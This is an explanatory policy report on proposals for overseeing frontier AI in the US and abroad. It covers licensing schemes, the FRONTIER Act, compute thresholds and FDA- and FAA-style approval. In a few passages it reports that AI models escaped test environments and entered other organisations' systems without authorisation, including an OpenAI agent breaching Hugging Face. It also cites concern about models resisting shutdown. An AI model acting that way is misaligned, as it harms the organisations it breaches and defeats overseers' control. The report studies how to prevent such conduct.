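# Proposals for Frontier AI Oversight, and How Concrete They Must Be to Win Political Support

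## What is being proposed, and what must a proposal specify?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write software, solve problems that take many steps, and increasingly act on computers with little supervision. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and 10^26 is a common threshold. A few companies build them, and no US company needs the government's permission to train or release one. Legislators, researchers, campaigners and some of the companies want to change how governments oversee this work. Their proposals range from one sentence to a 74-page bill. It is an open question how much detail a proposal needs before anyone will back it, and the answer depends on what counts as detail and as backing.

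Four harms dominate the debate. A model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that recent models already find flaws at unprecedented speed. Developers could lose control of a model, so that it acts outside its instructions or keeps running when someone tries to stop it. Smaller versions of this have happened. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, alongside incidents that OpenAI and Meta disclosed. Finally, AI systems could take over AI research and improve faster than people can check them. OpenAI's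 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, reports early signs of this in today's systems.

US bills group such harms under the term "catastrophic risk." The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a leading bipartisan bill, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. The definition does not list automated AI research separately. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, is revising the bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for such research, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,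 2026).

### The main proposals

The most familiar idea is a licensing agency. A developer would need government approval before training or releasing a model, much as a drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an aircraft maker needs it from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Several bills come close to this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a Department of Energy testing programme that models would have to go through before reaching the market. An earlier U.S. Senate bill would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further and would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced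 development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains.

Other proposals would have private bodies do the checking. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the biggest developers would have to hire one. A variant is modelled on FINRA, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under a government agency's supervision.

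Emergency powers, by contrast, let a company proceed until something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power and require companies to build the technical means to shut down their systems, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

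Chip controls apply to the hardware: export rules limit who may buy the most advanced chips, and monitoring schemes would track where the chips are and what they are used for. Lau and colleagues report that the latest version of one bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and Chinese remote access to them.

Finally, some people want a treaty with inspections, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, has drafted one. MIRI's *Summary* describes an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China. The council would act by unanimous consent and approve challenge inspections, and a technical body under the council would track chips. The treaty would cover computing clusters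 as small as 16 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a single Nvidia data-centre chip.

### Four levels of detail

These proposals are hard to compare because some are more detailed than others. A *demand* states a goal. A *design* names an institution and gives it powers. *Bill text* puts the design into language that a court can enforce, with definitions, deadlines and penalties. *Working rules* are the tests and procedures that officials and companies would follow. They specify what to run, on which version of the model, and what result counts as a failure. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General called for a global system of AI governance in July 2026. That call was a demand, while MIRI's council, inspections and chip threshold belong to a design, and its draft treaty is the international counterpart of bill text.

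One demand is that dangerous models be tested before release. Representative Josh Gottheimer made it on 17 November 2026, when he said it was important "to make sure we're actually looking at these models before they're deployed". Few people would object, partly because the demand doesn't specify who examines the models or what happens afterwards.

A proposal must specify who conducts the review and whether it is compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Gottheimer's argument that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His scheme therefore makes the review compulsory and assigns it to the National Security Agency (NSA).

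The bill text is the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November. Developers would give the NSA access to covered models, with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first release and again after substantial modification. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. Two provisions appear only in the bill text. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying, which makes the review close to a licence, but could deploy anyway if the government missed its deadline. Someone who liked the demand could reasonably dislike either provision.

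The Commerce Department would write this bill's working rules after enactment, and someone would have to decide how much help with a pathogen is too much. The closest thing already in operation is a voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026. Outsiders can't judge whether it would serve for a compulsory review, because they haven't seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

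It is easy to underestimate the work needed to turn a design into working rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for listing obligations that have to be met in sequence without stating their prerequisites. Severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits all depend on other work coming first. A legislature could enact every item on such a list and nobody would be able to comply.

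### Seven things a rule must settle

Asking whether a proposal answers seven questions is a better check than its level of detail, because a long bill can still be vague at the point that matters. The table applies these questions to the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026. The right-hand column shows what the Commerce Department would still have to decide, in most cases within 180 days of enactment.

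| Question | Answer in the bill | Left to later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for "large" and "very large" ones, by revenue and AI spending | Whether to raise the thresholds |
| What must they do? | All: publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Large: also publish and follow a risk framework, with a yearly compliance audit. Very large: also hire a licensed IVO | Minimum requirements for the framework |
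| What test applies? | The model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | Minimum requirements for assessments; each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods |
| Who judges? | The IVO in routine assessments; the Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | How an IVO gets, keeps or loses its licence |
| What can the judge order? | The IVO recommends corrective action. The Secretary can suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | When corrective action becomes mandatory |
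| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order, with prison for wilful violators | Little |
| When does it start, and who pays? | Frameworks and audits: one year after enactment. IVO assessments: a year after the first IVO with capacity gets its licence. Developers hire their own checkers and pay a registration fee | The size of the fee |

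The bill specifies penalties and procedure precisely but is much less exact about the test. To decide whether "benefits outweigh risks", someone must estimate the probability and size of both. The bill gives no figure or method for doing so, and the technology's worst outcomes have no track record. Because each IVO would bring its own benchmarks, two developers with similar models could face different tests, at least until Commerce sets a common minimum. Better drafting alone won't fix this, because scientists have not agreed on a measurement that legislators could write into the bill.

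Funding is also underspecified. The registration fee would cover only the cost of running the register of developers, so licensing the IVOs, reading their reports and preparing emergency orders would need other funding.

### What counts as political will

Campaigners often explain the lack of regulation by a lack of political will, and the phrase covers at least three things.

Public support means what people tell pollsters or how they vote, and there is plenty of it in a general form. An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that 64% of Americans think AI has been developing too fast, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In one exit poll at the November midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Because that question combined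 AI with data centres, it may have counted voters who were angry about electricity bills but had no view on licensing frontier models.

Lawmakers' commitments (the statements, co-sponsorships and votes that tie a politician to a position) have also grown. By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and more than two dozen House members had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But co-sponsoring a bill carries much less political risk than voting for it against a president's wishes. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which core ideas could reach a final law, or on preemption, meaning whether federal rules should displace state ones.

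Enactment means that a proposal has been signed into law, and it is the only one of the three that binds a developer. How much detail a proposal needs depends on which kind of support it seeks. A poll respondent reacts to a sentence, a co-sponsor to a summary and perhaps a draft, and a committee to the text line by line, so a proposal could be specific enough for one and far too vague for another.

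### The law in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. Trahan may now advance her revised version without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original.

Federal review of models is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before wider release, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before public release. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments when Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the agreements. It would be a small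 base for a regulator. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Binding US rules come from the states. California, New York and now Illinois impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers, and Illinois is the first to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The three laws are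 similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026).

The newest federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that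 Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

Its single page of commitments describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems they identify.

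The Accord leaves most of the seven questions unanswered. It outlines what a company should do and describes the kind of person who should check. It establishes no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns. The Accord carries no legal penalty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

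## Which developers and models would be covered?

A frontier AI law needs a coverage threshold, meaning an amount of computing power, revenue or spending above which its duties apply. Most drafts start with training compute, counted in FLOP. Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer can also calculate the compute before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists, and experts still argue about the tests. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and nearly all start-ups. Biometric Update describes the 10^26 threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as a deliberately high bar that separates frontier models from routine commercial AI.

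### Estimating training compute

A short formula gives a good estimate:

compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula ignores some smaller costs, but it is usually accurate enough to show whether a model is above or below a threshold.

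Many recent models send each token through only part of the network. For these, the number to use is the *active* parameters, the ones that do some work on a given token. Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26, so the EU would cover this model and the FRONTIER Act would not. A model with 1 trillion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

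This estimate covers only the first stage of training. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act also counts these later stages, which could push a model past the threshold. In reinforcement learning, generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes another six. The 200-billion-parameter model would pass 10^26 operations after about 40 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, if the developer trained on everything the model generated.

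The bill is less clear about a company that downloads someone else's model and modifies it. It adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a published model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP might therefore count as a frontier developer, although it could argue that it never performed most of those operations. The European Commission addressed this problem in 2025 guidelines, under which a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

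### Where the drafts draw the line

Proposals rarely use compute alone to decide who is covered. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June combines a compute threshold of 10^25 with a test of the company's size. Utah's HB 286 had a higher compute threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives no compute or revenue figure and instead defines its target by what the system can do.

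| Proposal or law | Test for the model | Test for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 10^26 FLOP | None for basic duties. Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion. All over 36 months | Federal bill |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Company proposal |
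| Sanders–Casar bill | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | None in the summary | Federal bill |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | None for basic duties. Large: revenue above $500 million in the previous year | In force |
| Utah's HB 286 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heaviest duties at $500 million a year or more | Died in the state Senate |
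| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" tier | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |

Coverage depends on whether a company must pass every test or only one, as well as on the thresholds. A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter either of the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers. A laboratory that raised $12 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a risk framework or hire an outside checker, however capable its model was. Anthropic's version would cover that laboratory, because heavy research spending alone is enough.

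The July figures may change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act as one of three serious current federal bills, along with the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. California's figure is already law, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) includes which companies should be subject to the rules among the design decisions the state still faces as it implements SB 53.

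The AI Kill Switch Act measures compute in dollars. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A dollar figure is easy to understand, but the amount of compute it buys changes with prices. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its top speed. Then $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the rental price halves, the same sum buys twice as much compute, and the bill covers fewer models.

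Because the bill covers only operators that offer their system to others, it might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes both structured tests and unreleased models.

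The Sanders–Casar definition avoids these accounting problems, but it is much harder to apply. Current models beat most people at some cognitive tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Someone would have to choose the tasks and the people to compare the model with, and decide how many tasks it could fail and still count as superintelligent. They would also have to judge which systems could "easily" be modified to reach that level, because the definition includes those too. Before starting a training run, a developer can calculate its FLOP count but not whether the model will meet this definition.

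### What a compute line misses

The most serious weakness of a compute threshold is that training keeps getting more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require 10^25 in a little over two years. If a model just above the threshold is dangerous now, an equally dangerous one would then fall well below it.

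The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances would normally be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do that. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

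The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a presumption rather than a strict cutoff like the FRONTIER Act's. The European Commission can raise or lower that figure and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, while the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. It suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense because the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

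A highly capable model can fall below these thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights (the trained parameters) of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, when the model performed about as well as leading US models on many tests. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula puts the training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the FRONTIER Act's.

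Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it work longer on each problem. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about a hundred times as much compute as one that writes 1,000, and it may solve problems that the shorter attempt could not. Running thousands of copies together increases both compute and capability further. None of this counts as training compute, so a model can become more dangerous in use while its official training compute figure stays the same.

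*Distillation* can also keep a capable model below the compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the compute used to train the student but does not mention the compute used to train the teacher or generate its outputs. A recital to the EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which closes part of the gap when one company owns both models. It helps less when a rival copies the outputs without permission. Anthropic's framework treats such copying as a security problem, with channels for developers to report these attacks.

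Open-weight models are hard to control as well as to count. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, remove its safeguards or train it further. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights may count as a "substantial modification", which could require a new public report. But that duty falls on the original developer, who can't recall the copies. Enforcement would be harder still against a foreign laboratory with no staff or assets in the United States.

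These are good reasons not to treat 10^26 as a measure of danger, but weaker reasons to drop it. A regulator can still use a compute threshold as a first filter to decide which models to examine closely, provided that somebody can add models the threshold misses. The July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't give anyone that power.

### Covering the company instead of the model

A law could regulate companies rather than individual models, which would avoid the need to count training operations. This would help cover models that a developer uses only internally, and companies whose risk comes from many mid-sized systems rather than one very large one. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach, since its heavier duties depend on the size of the business, but no duty applies until a company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

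Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, with Congress itself approving those worth $1 billion or more. The framework does not define "AI company", though nearly every large business now uses AI and many adapt models for their own products. Valuation is also a weak indicator of danger, and a company could move from one approval process to the other because investors valued it differently, even if its models had not changed.

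### How many models and firms does a line catch?

The number of covered models depends heavily on the compute threshold and the year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26, with more models added each year than the year before. The paper also considers a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Its median forecast for that threshold is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. However, a developer's obligations would then depend on what its competitors had trained, which they may keep secret.

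Outsiders already have difficulty calculating a model's training compute because leading developers seldom publish parameter and token counts. Anthropic's framework would bar evaluators from disclosing proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, so the public might not be able to check a developer's calculation.

The number of firms is much smaller. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among those that would meet the threshold in the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed. The later bill's top tier would probably cover a similar group, so the number of covered models can grow while the number of companies with the heaviest duties barely changes.

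### The politics of the number

That small group of companies is central to how sponsors promote these bills. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, stressed that it focuses on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Letting regulators raise thresholds but never lower them fits this message, because small firms know that a regulator can't extend the law to them by changing the threshold.

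California's legislators used the revenue test in much the same way. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes adding a $100 million threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Legislators later raised it, and the California State Assembly (2025) listed the increase among changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The final figure was $500 million. Anthropic's suggested threshold also rose, from around $100 million in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* to $500 million in the 2026 framework. These concessions gave up little, since the leading developers' revenues are far above either figure.

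A precise threshold also gives opponents a specific target. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, he argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Other critics complain that tiers favour incumbents. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the partisan newsletter amuse on X, concedes that the FRONTIER Act would not send a "garage lab" to a federal licensing board, but argues that a shortage of approved checkers could still limit who can compete.

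The threshold probably doesn't decide a bill's fate. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but imposed much lighter duties. Utah's HB 286 also had that threshold, along with a $500 million revenue test like California's. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then failed in the state Senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed".

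## How would an FDA- or FAA-style licence for AI work?

Under the strictest proposals, developers who meet a coverage threshold would need a government licence to train a model, release it, or both. Supporters usually cite drugs and aircraft, which have needed US government approval for decades. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this *approval regulation*, in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

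Tests and a regulator's veto can exist separately. California's SB 53 requires developers to report on safety but doesn't let officials block a release. An ordinary business licence can keep a firm out of a market without producing any evidence about its products. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the tests and the veto strengthen each other. Firms test more because the regulator usually wants more evidence than they would want for themselves, and the regulator can insist on good testing practice because firms need its approval.

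### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

A company with a new drug tests it on animals first, and needs the FDA's clearance before giving it to people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and works in patients. One phase can take from a few months to four years. AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment* explains that FDA staff and the company agree on the trial's "end points", the results that will count as success. Some end points are stand-ins, such as a shrinking tumour, which is quicker to measure than a lasting remission. After the trials, the company submits a huge dossier of results, and the FDA decides whether it may sell the drug.

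After approving a drug, the FDA can still inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, order further trials and take the drug off the market. But AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that these powers are much weaker than the power to refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. Companies cooperate largely because they will need the FDA to approve their future drugs.

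The FAA issues a *type certificate* to approve an aircraft's design and a separate *production certificate* to allow a factory to build copies. For each new design, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on a "certification basis", which lists every requirement the aircraft must meet. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) quotes two of the standing rules. Once a two-engine airliner is 400 feet above the runway, its available climb gradient must be at least 1.2%. Emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds "special conditions" for unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft to check the manufacturer's flight-test results.

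Production certificates have no obvious counterpart in AI, because copying a model is trivial. The nearest equivalent is probably approval of the data centres that train and store models.

Nuclear regulation is a closer analogy in one respect. A company needs a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it, so the regulator can object before anything dangerous is built. A licence to train a model would likewise let the regulator object before the model exists.

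### One model's route to approval

The most detailed design for an AI licence is Salvador's, which adapts the FAA's procedure for a hypothetical agency inside the Department of Energy. A developer planning the larger model from the last section would report the planned 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to the agency. This is above the design's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the approval process would begin.

Next, the developer would apply for permission to train the model. The application would describe the model's architecture, its training data, the schedule, the security of each data centre and the planned release. The developer would also forecast the model's performance at several checkpoints during training, with a margin of error for each. A board of officials and independent experts would examine the forecasts and could refuse permission if it found them unconvincing.

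The design gives the developer a reason to make those forecasts accurate. If the developer expects the half-trained model to solve 30 to 40% of a set of hacking tasks and the model solves 60%, it would have to revise its later forecasts and perhaps tighten security, and the board could pause training. Forecasting too low therefore risks a pause, while forecasting too high means paying for precautions that the model turns out not to need.

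During training, which usually takes months, the agency would list the requirements for release and the developer would write a plan for testing each one. Doing this early saves time. After training, the developer would run the tests and submit results as they arrived. Officials would watch some of the tests and repeat a sample, preferably without telling the developer which. They would have full access to the model, including its weights.

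Some requirements, such as "the model will not help an untrained person make a pathogen", would be too broad for a single test. For these, the developer would have to submit a structured argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

If the model failed a requirement, the developer could retrain it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower licence, such as one for vetted customers instead of the public. A successful applicant would get a "deployment card" listing the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. After release, the developer would report incidents, admit inspectors and retest the model as new tools made it more capable. The agency could fine the developer or suspend or revoke its certificate, although revocation would achieve little if the developer had already published the weights.

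This procedure is complete except for one large omission, the requirements themselves. Salvador says they should be specific, comprehensive and possible to demonstrate, but does not propose a list of them or any equivalent of the FAA's 1.2%, and remarks in a footnote that a sufficient list would probably be longer than the report.

Salvador also relies a good deal on aviation's safety record, citing only two deaths in US commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified that type of aircraft and, despite its detailed requirements, missed a fault in the flight-control software.

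### Where the analogy breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval workable and ask whether frontier AI meets them. Their first doubt is about what counts as the product. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so regulators can combine the experience of thousands of patients. A model changes when somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to new software. It is unclear how much change makes it a new product that needs a new licence, or how much regulators can learn about other versions from an accident with one.

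Carpenter and Ezell consider uncertainty about harm perhaps the most important problem. Drug regulators know to check for liver damage, and they have statistical methods for estimating how often a drug causes it. With frontier AI, people can describe some disasters but can't assign them probabilities, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Adversarial testing helps only with the scenarios testers imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

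An AI model can also be dangerous before release, whereas a failed drug usually harms nobody. A thief can steal the model's weights from the developer, and the incidents in which models left their test environments all happened without a release. If the government could veto only the release, it would act too late to prevent these harms. This is a strong argument for licensing training as well, though regulators would then have to judge a model that does not exist yet.

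A licensing system for AI would also need a way to detect violations. Doctors, pharmacists and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale, and AI has no such network. Banking relies on inspectors instead, and US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that cloud companies could help detect unreported training runs, since these need so much computing power. They also warn that developers could move to countries with weaker rules. The history of drug regulation is mildly reassuring here, because Europe gradually adopted stricter standards like those of the United States.

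The AI Now Institute would apply FDA-style approval to finished applications. Regulators can check an AI tool for reading X-rays against correct diagnoses, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use to test. For the underlying models, the institute suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle systemic risk. Approving applications makes sense for ordinary products, but it doesn't do much about the harms that dominate the frontier debate, because a person who wants help with a bioweapon can go straight to the underlying model.

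The institute's point about benefits is harder to answer. The FDA assesses both whether a drug works and whether it is safe, because it has to weigh benefit against risk. AI policy has concentrated on harm, and there is little agreed evidence of a model's benefits. The FRONTIER Act would face this problem immediately, because its test is whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk.

Carpenter and Ezell still do not reject approval regulation. They think lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, could produce the knowledge that a later licensing system would need. US drug regulation began without a veto over most new medicines and took most of a century to develop. But they admit that the worst AI accidents might leave no chance to learn from them.

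Some of that learning has since started, through state reporting laws and CAISI's assessments. But few people outside the government can learn from CAISI's work while its research stays unpublished.

### What the drafts specify

The fullest attempt to turn licensing into law is *Model Legislation* (2024) by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. It would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems into four tiers of concern. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading in *RTFB*, developers could train systems below 10^24 FLOP freely. Above that, they would have to register their training plans, test the system every month, and stop if it scored 80% on any of several benchmarks. A "high-concern" system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment.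 A substantial change would require a new permit.

The threshold is a hundred times lower than the one in the FRONTIER Act, and it would have covered DeepSeek-V3. To limit the burden, the draft offers a form of less than two pages for uses such as weather forecasting and fraud detection. The draft is much vaguer about what earns a permit. Officials would score each application on factors such as evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning it reliably does what its developers intend, but the agency would decide the passing score. The Center for AI Policy published a revised version in 2025.

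In December 2024, two Republican U.S. senators, two Democrats and an independent introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616). It sets a narrower test, under which a new AI Safety Review Office would assess whether a model adds too much chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk compared with what a person could do without it. The office could not require tests for other risks, such as loss of control. Before deployment, a developer would run the office's evaluation and submit the results. The office could then start a 90-day review and prohibit deployment.

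The office would not have to review any model, and if it did nothing, the developer could go ahead with the release. The bill also does not clearly require a developer to wait for a review to finish, although it allows the Secretary of Commerce to set timelines later. A developer could therefore argue that it may release a model the day after submitting its results. One additional sentence in the bill would fix this and turn an optional veto into something much closer to a licence.

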